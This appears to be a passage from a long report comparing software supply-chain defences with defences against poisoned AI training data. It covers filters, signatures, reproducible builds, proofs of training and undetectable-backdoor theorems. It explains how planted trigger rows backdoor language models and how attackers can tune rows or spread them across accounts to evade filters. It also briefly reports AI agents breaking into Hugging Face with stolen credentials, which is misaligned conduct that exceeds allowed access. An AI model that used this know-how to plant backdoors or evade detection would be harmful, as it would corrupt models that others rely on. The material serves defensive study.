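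However, nobody has shown that 25 is safe. Researchers usually report the smallest number they found to work, and a simpler behavior or a more susceptible model might need fewer. Developers also train on the same rows several times.

Preference data may be more robust. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers in general. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, 5% would be 5,000. The poisoned pairs would be harder for a filter to detect, though, if the attacker had only swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels.

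An attacker who knows about the filter can plant more rows. The attacker needs to plant 2,500 for 250 to remain after a filter that removes 90% of them, and a curator who reads 200 random rows before filtering is then almost certain to see a poisoned one. The table also shows the same 250 rows in a mixture as large as Rufus-Air's.

| Rows in total | Poisoned rows | Chance that 200 random rows include one | Poisoned rows left after the filter | Clean rows lost |
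|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 250 | 39% | 25 | about 998 |
| 100,000 | 2,500 | 99.4% | 250 | 975 |
| 9.01 million | 250 | 0.6% | 25 | about 90,000 |

Combining an imperfect filter with a modest amount of reading works better than either alone, at least in the smaller dataset. In the large mixture, reading random examples is nearly useless, and it makes more sense to check each source dataset before combining them.

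The weak point in this arithmetic is the assumption that the filter has a separate 90% chance of catching each poisoned row. An attacker's rows usually resemble one another, so a filter that misses one may well miss them all. A 90% detection rate could mean that the filter removes every poisoned row in nine attacks out of ten and none in the tenth. An attacker who can test the filter in advance would keep adjusting the rows until it missed all 250.

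One flagged row should not be enough to reject a whole dataset. On a package registry, one malicious file is reason enough to withdraw a release, since the file can do its damage alone and users can go back to the previous version. But the filter above would flag about 1,000 rows in a perfectly clean dataset of 100,000. Even if its false-alarm rate were one in a million, a single-flag rule would still reject roughly one in ten clean datasets of that size.

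Counting flags is only slightly better. The poisoned dataset would get about 1,220 flags against 1,000 for a clean one, which is far more than chance would explain if the filter's false-alarm rate were exactly 1% everywhere. But a dataset of medical questions or crime fiction could easily produce that many extra flags without being poisoned.

Once a person has confirmed that a flagged example is poisoned, they can use it to find others. Someone who finds a recipe that ends in "Quack" and works out that the purple teapot triggers it can search for the phrase and delete the other 249 rows, including the 25 that the filter missed. This is an advantage of working with text, and it makes the first confirmed example worth a great deal of effort. But whoever planted those rows may have planted others with a different trigger, so it is prudent to set aside everything from the same contributor until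 somebody can explain how the rows got there. The curator can do this only if they recorded who contributed what.

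## Does checking the publisher and the file protect users?

Package registries also check who is publishing an upload and whether the file that reaches users is the one the publisher sent. Neither check has to recognize malicious content, so both could work just as well on a dataset whose poisoned rows look ordinary. But each verifies only one narrow fact, and attackers have found ways around both.

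### Vetting maintainers

npm and PyPI let newcomers publish without finding out who they are. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) simulated what would happen if npm vetted its most influential maintainers: confirmed their identities, taught them basic security and made sure their accounts were well protected. The measure was how many maintainers the user of an average package implicitly trusts. Vetting about 140 people cut that number in half, and vetting about 600 could bring it below five.

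The simulation stops counting a maintainer once npm has vetted them, which assumes that vetted maintainers are safe. An identity check might have deterred whoever was using the name Jia Tan, but a well-funded attacker could recruit someone with genuine identity documents. Vetting also fails if a maintainer hands a package over to someone the registry hasn't vetted. event-stream's creator would probably have passed any reasonable check, but he gave right9ctrl full publishing rights.

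### Protecting the account

Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a one-time code from a phone app. GitHub, which owns npm, phased in a 2FA requirement for maintainers of popular npm packages during 2022. The first stage, on 1 February, covered the 100 packages with the most dependents, which are other packages that rely on them (GitHub, *Top-100 npm package maintainers now require 2FA*, 2022). The top 500 followed on 31 May (GitHub, *Top-500 npm package maintainers now require 2FA*, 2022). The last stage began on 1 November and covered every package with more than 1 million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependents (GitHub, *High-impact package maintainers now require 2FA*, 2022).

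PyPI's rule is broader. Since 1 January 2024, every user has needed 2FA to upload files or manage a project (Fiedler, 2024, *2FA Required for PyPI*). Fiedler reported an earlier incident in which an attacker took over a poorly protected account and removed its owner from four projects but did not change any code.

It is hard to say how many takeovers these rules prevented. PyPI's annual review (2025) lists 2,221 account recoveries and more than 2,000 malware reports, but does not compare takeovers before and after the requirement. The nearest measurement comes from Google. According to *Simple But Not Secure* (2024), Google had turned on two-step login for 150 million accounts by the end of 2021 and reported a 50% fall in account theft. Maintainers of popular packages are more valuable targets than most Google users, so attackers may try harder to get past the second step.

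In July 2025, attackers emailed PyPI users and asked them to verify their addresses at pypj.org, with a "j" in place of the "i". PyPI's *Incident Report* (2025) explains that this site relayed traffic to and from the real one, so users saw PyPI's real pages and entered their passwords. The attackers could also relay a one-time code before it expired. They got into four accounts and used one to create an access token and upload two malicious releases of the num2words package.

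A security key, a small device or browser feature that itself responds to the login request, would have stopped the attackers. The key's response is tied to the site's address, so a response made for pypj.org does not work at pypi.org. By the end of 2025, just over half of PyPI's active users had a second factor of this kind.

Email is another weak point. npm sends the second factor by email by default, and *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026) points out that this gives no protection if the maintainer has let the email domain expire, because anyone can then buy the domain and receive its mail, including password resets. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) quotes a developer who says he bought the lapsed domain of a package's only author for $8. A password reset would then have let him send code to roughly 70,000 companies. PyPI now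 periodically checks for expired domains. Since June 2026, npm has blocked high-impact accounts from making changes for 72 hours after a change of email address. This gives the real owner time to object, but it does little if the owner is no longer paying attention.

2FA also protects only the login. Automated systems cannot type in a code, so npm let them publish with access tokens that skipped this step, and the Shai-Hulud worm stole such tokens in September 2025, almost three years after npm's last 2FA stage. GitHub has been restricting tokens ever since:

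- In October 2025, GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) cut the default life of new publishing tokens from 30 days to seven and set a maximum of 90.
- In November, according to GitHub's *npm security update* (2025), npm stopped issuing its older "classic" tokens.
- At the end of July 2026, tokens that skip 2FA lost the power to add maintainers or create more tokens, as GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) describes.
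- In January 2027 these tokens will also lose the power to publish directly, The Hacker News (2026) reports.

The shorter token lifetimes help against a thief who waits months to use a stolen token, but they do almost nothing against a worm like ChainDrop, which began spreading within minutes.

### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing lets maintainers publish packages without a long-lived token that could leak. The maintainer tells the registry in advance which repository and workflow (a script of automated steps) may publish a package. When that workflow runs, the build service gives it a short-lived signed credential. The registry checks that the credential is for the right repository and workflow before accepting the upload.

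More than 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025, and it accounted for over 20% of the files uploaded that year. Trusted publishing proves that a release came through the approved workflow. However, a malicious maintainer, a newcomer who has been handed the project, or a thief who controls the maintainer's GitHub account can also use that workflow.

### Checksums, signatures and attestations

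A checksum, or hash, shows whether a file is identical to the one it was computed from. It catches damage and tampering on the way to the user, but it doesn't catch malware that the maintainer uploads, because the checksum is computed from the file that already contains the malware.

A signature proves that the holder of a particular secret key approved the file. If maintainers kept their keys separate from their registry accounts, a thief who stole only the account could not sign a release. Critics quoted by InfoQ complain that npm has rejected proposals for this kind of signing for a decade, although Linux distributions have had it since the 1990s. Another developer replied that distributions are safer mainly because fewer people can publish and updates arrive more slowly, and that a compromised build system would sign malware too.

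A provenance attestation also records where a file came from. Requiring one would have made the xz and event-stream attacks harder. If users had accepted only files that an official build service had made from the public repository, the attackers would have had to put all their code, including the altered xz build script, where others could see it.

The protection depends on users refusing files without an attestation, which few can practically do yet because only 17% of PyPI uploads in 2025 included one. That share should rise, because projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool now produce attestations by default, according to Sigstore, the project behind the signing technology.

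### TanStack's malicious releases

The Shai-Hulud wave of 11 May 2026 began with TanStack, a family of free libraries for building web applications. An attacker published the first malicious releases through the project's own trusted publishing. TanStack's *Postmortem* reconstructs how:

1. The attacker made a public copy of a TanStack repository and used it to propose a change to the original. One of TanStack's workflows measured how each proposal affected the size of the finished program. It ran the attacker's code automatically, without a maintainer's approval.
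2. The code put malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the project's workflows shared to save time. The attacker then replaced the proposal with an empty one and closed it.
3. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted someone else's harmless fix, which started the release workflow. It loaded the malicious files from the cache and ran them. They searched the build machine's memory for the short-lived publishing credential and used it to upload packages directly to npm.

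The attacker didn't need a password or an npm token. Its short lifetime didn't prevent the attack because the malware used the credential immediately. The release workflow's own publishing step never ran because the malicious files had made the tests fail.

TanStack and the GitHub Advisory Database (2026) confirm that the uploads used the project's genuine trusted-publishing identity, but neither says whether the attestations were valid. SLSA (2026), which maintains the main provenance standard, says they were. The attestations named the correct build service, repository, workflow and branch, and were indistinguishable from those on TanStack's normal releases.

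ChainDrop's malicious packages also had valid attestations, but those pointed to a repository that contained the malicious files. TanStack's attestations pointed to clean source code, so a careful user who followed them back to the repository would have found no malware.

npm's attestations reach only Build Level 2 of the SLSA standard, according to the SLSA project, although several news outlets reported that the packages met Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and an authenticated statement. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build can't alter another's cache or reach the signing credentials. The SLSA project has an interest in defending its standard, but TanStack's account supports its position, because the attack needed both a shared cache and a credential that the malware could reach. Level 3 would not have stopped ChainDrop, because an isolated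 build would still have packaged the malicious source.

In June 2026, GitHub made the shared cache read-only for workflows that strangers can trigger. It also changed a standard tool so that it no longer fetches strangers' code in the riskiest situations unless a project explicitly allows it. TanStack had identified a broader weakness in its own setup, which was that nobody had to approve individual releases. npm's staged publishing, introduced in May, addresses this by holding a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. An attacker who hijacked the workflow would still need that approval. However, projects have to opt in, and a maintainer who approves releases out of habit might approve a malicious one.

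### How the checks hold up against each attack

Names need a separate check because a typosquatter can pass most other checks with a security key, a trusted workflow and a valid attestation for their own repository. PyPI now flags a new project whose name looks like an imitation of an existing one. This should catch many misspellings, but a check that counts changed letters could easily miss easy-day-js, the malicious copy of dayjs in the Mastra attack.

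| Check | Malicious maintainer | Handover to a stranger | Stolen account | Lookalike name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | May expose a false identity, but not bad intentions | Works only if the newcomer is vetted too | Helps if it leads to better account security | Helps users who install only from vetted people |
| 2FA | No help | No help | Stops many password thefts; a security key also stops relayed logins | No help |
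| Trusted publishing | No help | No help | Leaves no long-lived token to steal, but fails if the thief controls the repository or workflow | No help |
| Checksum | No help | No help | Protects users who stay on an earlier, known version | No help |
| Maintainer's signature | No help | Shows a change of key, if anyone checks | Helps if the thief lacks the key | Helps users who know the real key |
| Provenance attestation | Exposes a file built outside the official system | Same as for a malicious maintainer | Fails if the thief controls the repository or build | Helps users who require the real repository |
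| Name check | No help | No help | No help | Catches close imitations |

None of the checks stops a patient insider who publishes malicious source through the proper channels. SLSA's newer rules for source code come closest, because users could insist on proof that a second person had reviewed each change. Providing that proof would be difficult for the many packages, like event-stream, that have only one maintainer.

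### Expired domains in image datasets

Just as someone could have taken over an npm package by buying an $8 domain, an attacker can tamper with the image datasets that the NSA guidance warns about by buying a lapsed web address and replacing the pictures. Each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the curator looked at them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied ten such datasets, and the guidance's $60 figure comes from this research.

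At 2023 prices, controlling at least 0.01% of each dataset cost less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which has 408 million images, that is about 40,000 images. To find out whether anyone would download them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests that arrived. They returned an error for every image, but identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

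Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Another version of the attack, meant to make a safety filter label a chosen picture as indecent, worked more than 90% of the time. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the attack, and found none.

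The remedy, a checksum for every image, takes little space. A common type of checksum is 32 bytes, so LAION-5B's five billion images would need about 160 gigabytes, while the images take up several hundred terabytes. The bigger problem is lost data, because websites often resize or recompress pictures for innocent reasons, and any such change makes the check fail. Within nine months of LAION-400M's release, about 183 million of its images, or 45%, had changed noticeably by Carlini and colleagues' measure, and a strict check would have thrown out at least those.

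Maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended checks, and Carlini and colleagues supplied the code to add them to the most popular download program. However, three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no checksums. Two older face datasets had them, but almost none of the programs people used to download those datasets checked them. LAION-5B's curators had published checksums of the addresses and captions, which cannot show whether a picture has changed.

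Checksums also fail when the curator's copy is already bad. Carlini and colleagues showed how this could happen with Wikipedia, which many language datasets include. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but dataset curators work from snapshots that Wikipedia makes twice a month. The snapshot program visits articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given page and edit the page just before. The bad text stays in the snapshot permanently, and every later checksum will confirm that the snapshot is authentic.

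To counter this attack, they recommended visiting the pages in random order, or waiting before adding recent edits so that moderators have time to undo the bad ones. Similarly, since July 2026, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies has waited until a release is three days old before suggesting it, except for security fixes.

### Signatures and names on dataset hubs

Instruction and preference datasets are mostly text, and curators usually upload the text itself instead of a list of web addresses, so anyone who downloads from the hub avoids the expired-domain problem. Hugging Face's version-controlled repositories also give each version an identifier computed from its contents, and a developer who records that identifier can get exactly the same files again. A developer who requests a dataset only by name gets the newest version, which carries the same risk as accepting any later version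 of a package.

Almost all of the account protection used for software packages should also work for datasets, because a thief with a curator's token can replace a dataset as easily as a package. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had 14 such credentials. Two-factor authentication would help only if it also limited what a leaked token could do, as npm's recent changes are meant to.

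Signing is much less advanced for datasets than for models. In July 2026, OpenSSF's working group still only hoped to extend its signing to datasets.

A verified-organization mark shows that a hub has confirmed who runs an account, which is a simpler check than a signature provides. It would help a developer choose among three copies of a particular laboratory's dataset, but users have to notice when the mark is missing. The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter became popular even though its account was called Open-OSS, and any name checks the hub had at the time did not keep it out.

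Name checks are also harder to design for a hub. An ordinary npm name can belong to only one package, but Hugging Face identifies a repository by its owner and name together, so any number of accounts can publish a repository called "privacy-filter". Many people reuse a name for good reasons, such as sharing a translated or cleaned copy of a dataset. A check that blocked every close match would block these copies too, so a warning that shows which copy is the original would be more useful.

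### Publishers who did not write the rows

Even if every dataset were signed, the signature would identify only the publisher. The rows may come from websites, AI models, or thousands of people. Amazon's signature on its Rufus-Air mixture of 17 datasets would prove that Amazon released the mixture, but not that anyone there knew where each record came from.

Software has a version of this problem, since a package's signature doesn't cover the packages it depends on. But those usually remain separate files, and each can have its own signature. A dataset curator, by contrast, generally copies rows into a new file and changes them. Suppose the basil record from earlier had its author's signature, and a later curator renamed the "instruction" field to "prompt" to match the rest of a mixture. The advice about basil would be the same, but the signature would no longer match.

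The curator could sign the converted record and link it to the original, as Google's researchers proposed for whole datasets. Users would then have to trust the curator's conversion, or repeat it themselves. For model-written rows, the link could include the model's name and the prompt. That would not show whether the model had a backdoor or a hidden trait, which the experiments on subliminal learning suggest it might pass on.

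The TanStack compromise suggests that signatures won't solve dataset poisoning. TanStack's attestations accurately described the official workflow, but the attacker had inserted something earlier. A curator who combines 17 public datasets gives outsiders many more chances to do the same, and they don't need to break into anything.

### The case for accountability

A supporter of signing could reply that it helps even if it doesn't prove that data is safe. People are more careful, and perhaps more honest, when their names are attached to their work. Investigators also have fewer places to look when they have a good record of who published what.

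Signatures most strongly deter people with a reputation to lose. An employee of a known laboratory who planted bad rows under a personal signature would be taking a serious risk. Signatures do little to deter someone like right9ctrl, who could abandon the account and open another. If the attacker has stolen an account, the signature first implicates the victim. Deterrence therefore depends on whether anyone confirmed the publisher's identity and whether the publisher kept control of the account, which are weaker checks earlier in the chain.

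These checks help investigators more reliably than they protect users. TanStack's team found the vulnerable workflow and the attacker's copy of the repository about two hours after the malicious releases. The team could match those releases to two specific runs of the release workflow, which probably sped up the search.

Similar records would help with a dataset. Suppose 20 people each contributed 5,000 rows, and someone confirms that one row is poisoned. With a signed record of who contributed what, a reviewer can start with that contributor's 5,000 rows. At ten seconds a row, reading them takes about 14 hours, compared with 278 for all 100,000. The curator should keep this record out of the text the model trains on, because in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, the model learned to use a name attached to the poisoned rows as a trigger.

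An attacker who expects such a search can spread the bad rows across many accounts. If 250 accounts each contribute one bad row and a few good ones, tracing a bad row to its account leads only to a few good rows. Opening that many accounts leaves traces, such as similar sign-up dates, and a curator can make the attack slower and harder by accepting rows only from people with some history. If the curator skips these checks and signs the finished dataset, users may trust the bad rows because they trust the curator.

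## Can a dataset or a trained model be rebuilt and compared?

Users who rely on a signature have to trust whoever made the file. A reproducible build gives an identical file whenever anyone repeats it from the same source, so users can check the file themselves. How far this applies to datasets and models depends on which steps an outsider can repeat and what a matching result would prove.

### How people check a build

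To check a package, a verifier takes the exact source code behind it, builds it with the same tools and commands the maintainer used, and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the published file. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes this method, says it is needed because anyone can inspect the source of free software, but nearly everyone installs files that somebody else compiled. If several unconnected people build the public source and all produce a file identical to the published one, an attacker who tampered with the maintainer's build must have tampered with theirs too.

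Two builds of the same source can differ even when nobody has tampered with them, for example because the build program records the time or the name of the folder it ran in. Developers know how to remove most of these differences. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder problem, which is that a verifier who has only the published file must first work out which source, tools and commands produced it.

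Debian mostly avoids this detective work because its own machines build its packages and record the tools they used. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* announced that new packages must be reproducible before they can enter the testing branch, which will become the next release. Over 98% of packages were already reproducible, according to Borisov's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*. Reproducible Builds also runs a stricter test, building each package twice under deliberately different conditions, and 95.4% pass.

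On npm and PyPI, maintainers build packages wherever they like and upload the finished file. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild thousands of these packages automatically from public records. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) ran two rebuilding tools on popular PyPI releases that contained only Python code, the easiest kind to rebuild.

| Packages | Rebuild finished | Matched, of those that finished | What counted as a match |
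|---|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, harsher test | 99% | 97% | Identical files |
| npm, without provenance attestations | 51% | 53% | Same code, ignoring differences in metadata |
| PyPI, without provenance attestations | 49% | 65% | Same code, ignoring differences in metadata |
| Popular PyPI releases, Macaron tool | 68% | 15% | Identical files |
| Popular PyPI releases, OSS Rebuild tool | 57% | 19% | Identical files |

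Overall, Solarin and colleagues could verify about 27% of the npm packages and 32% of the PyPI packages in these samples. The true shares are lower because the researchers left out packages with no link to a public repository. Most mismatches had innocent causes. One package differed because its maintainer had used version 3.2.3 of a tool and the rebuild used version 3.2.6.

Poor records seem to explain more of this than Python itself does. Nix, another system for distributing software, stores a complete recipe for every package. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) found that 98.28% of Nix's Python packages were reproducible in April 2023, up from 27.64% in December 2017.

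Even good records become less useful over time. Reproducible Builds summarizes a study of F-Droid, a catalogue of Android apps. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once reproduced exactly. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those still matched the originals. Most failures came from dependencies that had disappeared.

### Rebuilding xz and event-stream

A rebuild would have missed the xz backdoor if the verifier had started from Jia Tan's release archive, as Debian did. The archive contained the altered build script, so any uncompromised machine that built a Debian package from it would have run the script and produced the same backdoored library. Jia Tan's second patch to the project, in November 2021, even fixed an apparent reproducibility problem, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*.

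Comparing the archive with the public repository would have exposed the extra script, but only among many other differences. Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, an audit by a Debian developer, makes the same comparison for a later, clean version of xz. That archive has dozens of files that the repository legitimately lacks, including one of 26,434 lines. The audit concludes that a diligent packager could not reasonably have caught the malicious script. The only visible oddity was the serial number in the script's header, which was 30 where the ordinary copy had 3.

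Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, suggests building xz once from the archive and once from the repository, then comparing the finished libraries. Harmless extra files should make no difference to the library, so any difference is a reason to investigate. Malka tried this on NixOS, a Linux distribution based on Nix. The two libraries were identical for a clean version of xz, but also for the backdoored version, because the malicious script checked its build environment and did nothing on NixOS. When Malka changed a setting to make the build look like one for an RPM package, the library from the archive grew from 210 to 258 kilobytes and contained function names that investigators had linked to the backdoor.

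So the method works only where the backdoor is active, as it was in Debian and Fedora. It also requires a program that builds reproducibly, as xz did in all 17 snapshots of the NixOS collection that Malka tested. Arch Linux took the simpler course of building xz directly from the repository, starting on the day Freund warned the distributions.

A rebuild of event-stream 3.3.6 would probably have matched its source, because right9ctrl had added the new dependency openly in the public repository. A rebuild of flatmap-stream 0.1.1 would not have matched, because the minified file on npm contained code that was missing from the copy on GitHub. A verifier who checked only event-stream would therefore have missed the attack.

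Copay's public source was clean too. But anyone who rebuilt the wallet app with the same dependencies and release command would have run the malicious code, which would have inserted itself into their copy as it had into the developers'. In the code that Arvanitis and colleagues published, the malware also restored the altered barcode file when the build program exited, so a developer who checked the file afterwards would have found nothing.

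The same distinction applies to the two large npm attacks of 2026. Rebuilding from source would have exposed TanStack's malicious packages, because the source was clean, but not ChainDrop's first packages, whose source was already malicious.

A match therefore proves that a file was built from a particular source using particular tools. Someone still has to read the source for malicious code, and even a careful reader will miss it if it is in the tools.

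### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

In 1984, Ken Thompson described an attack through the tools that uses a rigged compiler, which Magill compares with poisoned training data. The attacker adds malicious changes to the compiler's source code, compiles it once, then deletes the changes from the source. The resulting compiler puts them back whenever it compiles a new version of itself, even though the source looks clean.

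An ordinary rebuild can't expose this. Everyone who builds the clean source with the rigged compiler gets the same rigged file.

David Wheeler published an answer in 2005, called diverse double-compiling, and proved in his 2009 doctoral dissertation that it works under stated assumptions. The verifier first compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second compiler from an independent maker. The result will differ from the suspect file, because two compilers translate the same source differently, but it should behave as the source specifies. The verifier then compiles the same source again, using that result as the compiler. If the suspect compiler does only what its source specifies and the build is reproducible, the final file will match the suspect file bit for bit.

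The second compiler can have flaws, or even backdoors, as long as none of the backdoors would corrupt this test in the same way.

### Rebuilding a dataset from its sources

Much of a curator's work, such as converting and filtering records, is ordinary data processing that gives the same result every time. If a curator publishes the scripts and the exact version of every source, outsiders can repeat this work and compare hashes, as Cesarano and Monperrus suggest.

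A mismatch in a dataset is also easier to investigate than one in a program. Suppose the curator of the cooking dataset claims that all 10,000 records came from a recipe forum's archive, but an outsider who repeats the extraction gets 9,950. Sorting the two sets and comparing them row by row isolates the other 50, where anyone can read the quacks. But if the attacker had posted the teapot recipes on the forum, the rebuild would match because the source itself would contain them, just as a rebuild from the xz archive would have matched.

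Sources also disappear, as F-Droid's dependencies did, and websites change. A curator who wants others to be able to repeat the work has to keep a copy of the raw material, but copyright or privacy law may prohibit sharing it.

Text from a closed model is the hardest to regenerate. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model used to generate the Alpaca dataset, in January 2024, so nobody can run the same prompts through it again. Models that stay online can change under the same name. In a test that Cesarano and Monperrus cite, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months.

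Open models are better for this purpose because anyone can keep a copy of the weights. A model produces probabilities for the next token, and a program usually picks one at random, so a curator would have to record the prompts, the settings and the random seed (the number from which a computer generates its random choices). Even these records may not be enough to reproduce the output. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model the same prompt 1,000 times with the random choice turned off and got 80 different answers. The server processed requests in groups, and the size of the group affected how it rounded its sums. When they rewrote the calculations to avoid this, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

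A verifier who has the model's weights can also check a row without regenerating it, by computing how probable the recorded answer is under the model that supposedly produced it. Sensible advice about basil would have a normal score, but "Quack" at the end would be extremely improbable unless the curator had secretly asked for it. The number lists from the subliminal learning experiments would be much harder to catch this way, because each list is probably about as likely with the hidden instruction as without it.

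### A second source for model-written text

Wheeler's test works because a programming language defines what each program must do, so two compilers that haven't been tampered with must produce programs that behave the same way. But a question put to a language model, such as one about basil, has many good answers. Two untampered models will answer it differently, so a difference between their answers isn't evidence of tampering.

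Some rows have an answer that a second source can confirm. A different model or an ordinary program can check the result of a calculation, and a curator can run code against tests, but code that passes its tests can still contain a security flaw.

Preference data may be the most promising case, because a second judge only has to choose between two existing answers. Suppose an attacker has swapped the labels on 50 pairs that mention a purple teapot, and the second judge normally disagrees with unaltered labels a quarter of the time. The judge would disagree with about 37 or 38 of the swapped pairs, compared with 12 or 13 if they had not been altered. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, those roughly 25 extra disagreements would be hard to notice among the 2,500 or so expected anyway, but a search for words that occur unusually often in the disputed pairs could find "purple" and "teapot".

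For other rows, a developer could keep the requests, discard the answers and have an unrelated model write new ones. This is safer than having a model paraphrase the old answers, a defense that failed against the Phantom Transfer attack. But the developer loses whatever made the original answers worth downloading, and the new model could have a backdoor of its own. It is also hard to be sure that two models are unrelated, because so many developers train on other models' output. Wheeler needed a second compiler that did not share the first one's backdoor, and nobody has a reliable way to establish that two language models don't share one.

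### Why repeated training gives different weights

Rebuilding a trained model means repeating its training, which by default gives a different result each time because of the rounding differences described earlier. These differences depend on the order in which the processors add numbers, which can vary between runs on one machine and with the processor model, the number of processors and the software version. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports that changing a single starting weight by the smallest possible amount made the finished models vary about as much as changing every random choice in training.

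Developers can force the processors to add numbers in a fixed order, so Cesarano and Monperrus go too far in calling training inherently non-reproducible. Fixing the order does slow training, however. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured the slowdown for image models in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*. In the worst cases, training took 196%, 241% or 746% longer, depending on the type of graphics processor. PyTorch, the most widely used training software, has a setting for deterministic operations, but according to its documentation, results may still differ across versions or types of hardware.

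*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to get identical training results on different processors. The trainer calculates in higher precision than necessary, rounds the results and records the direction of rounding whenever a number falls close to the boundary. An auditor with a different processor uses those records to round the same way. The method produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia processor, both for an image model and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. Identical results are therefore possible, although this GPT-2 model is tiny by current standards.

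### Proofs of training data

An auditor may not need identical weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way for a trainer to convince a verifier that a model came from a particular dataset:

1. The trainer commits in advance to the random seed, so that they cannot try many seeds and keep a convenient one.
2. During training, the trainer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, along with a record of which examples the model saw between them.
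3. The verifier picks a few stretches between checkpoints, repeats the training and checks that the result is close to the trainer's next checkpoint.
4. For other stretches, the verifier uses a cheaper test. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on, so if a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the examples in the record, the trainer probably did not use them.

In experiments with language models, these checks caught every published attack on earlier such schemes. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address small additions to the data and so cannot yet detect backdoors. A trainer who left 10,000 genuine records in the log and secretly added 50 teapot records might well pass the checks.

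Exact replication would close that gap, because even one unlisted row would change the weights, but an auditor would have to repeat the whole run. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work of settling a dispute. Several companies run the same training with software that fixes the order of every addition. If their results differ, a referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and recomputes only that one. The client gets the right model as long as one company is honest, but must pay for the training at least twice.

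A third approach is for the trainer to prove cryptographically that each step was correct, without revealing the data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports such a proof for an image model with 10 million weights. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, but creating it took about 15 minutes for every training step, and language models have hundreds or thousands of times as many weights. Hardware that signs a record of what it ran would be much faster. In 2026, Cesarano and Monperrus judged that neither signed hardware records nor statistical comparison of repeated runs yet existed at the scale of the largest models.

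All these proofs have the same limit as a reproducible build. They connect a model to its data, so if the trainer downloaded the teapot records in good faith and listed them honestly, every check would pass.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If repeating the training is too expensive, a user might examine the finished model instead. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no such examination can work in every case. Their two main results concern a malicious company that trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications into "approve" and "reject".

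One applies to users who can only send inputs to the model and see its answers. The company adds a hidden part that checks whether an input contains a valid digital signature, encoded in tiny changes to the input's numbers. If it does, the model gives the answer the company wants. Without the secret signing key, nobody can find an input on which the altered model and the original differ, except with negligible probability. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security does. Someone who could inspect the model's structure might notice the extra part.

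The other result covers users who have the training data as well as all the weights. It applies to a simpler method called random Fourier features, in which the first layer of the model is made of random numbers that training never changes. The company draws these numbers from a distribution that looks like ordinary noise but has a secret pattern, and otherwise follows the training procedure exactly. Anyone who knows the pattern can change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. Telling this model from one without the pattern would require an efficient way to solve continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe cannot be solved efficiently.

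The theorem assumes that the attacker controls the training, so it does not show that a stranger who contributes 50 rows could hide a backdoor this well. The second result also concerns a much simpler kind of model than a chatbot. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to larger neural networks and language models, but they needed a stronger cryptographic assumption. Even where a theorem rules out a perfect test, other tests could still catch most of the backdoors people actually plant.

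The random-features attack shows why Choi and colleagues wanted the trainer to commit to a random seed. In this attack, the company leaves the data and the training procedure alone and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who let the company supply those numbers would repeat the training exactly and get the same backdoor.

### Fully open releases and the cost of retraining

Most open models are released with their weights but not their training data, so outsiders can't attempt any of these checks. The best-known exception is the Olmo family, for which the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data, the code and many intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders can search the data for a suspicious phrase, repeat a short stretch of training from a checkpoint, or leave out a dataset and see what changes. They can't regenerate the rows that were generated with closed models,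 and unless the training was deterministic, they can't confirm the final weights exactly.

Repeating the whole process, however, is expensive. The *Olmo 3* report puts the work on its largest model at about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. By comparison, Dietrich and White made about 20,900 attempts to rebuild Python packages in 24 days on a single Apple computer, or roughly 100 seconds per attempt.

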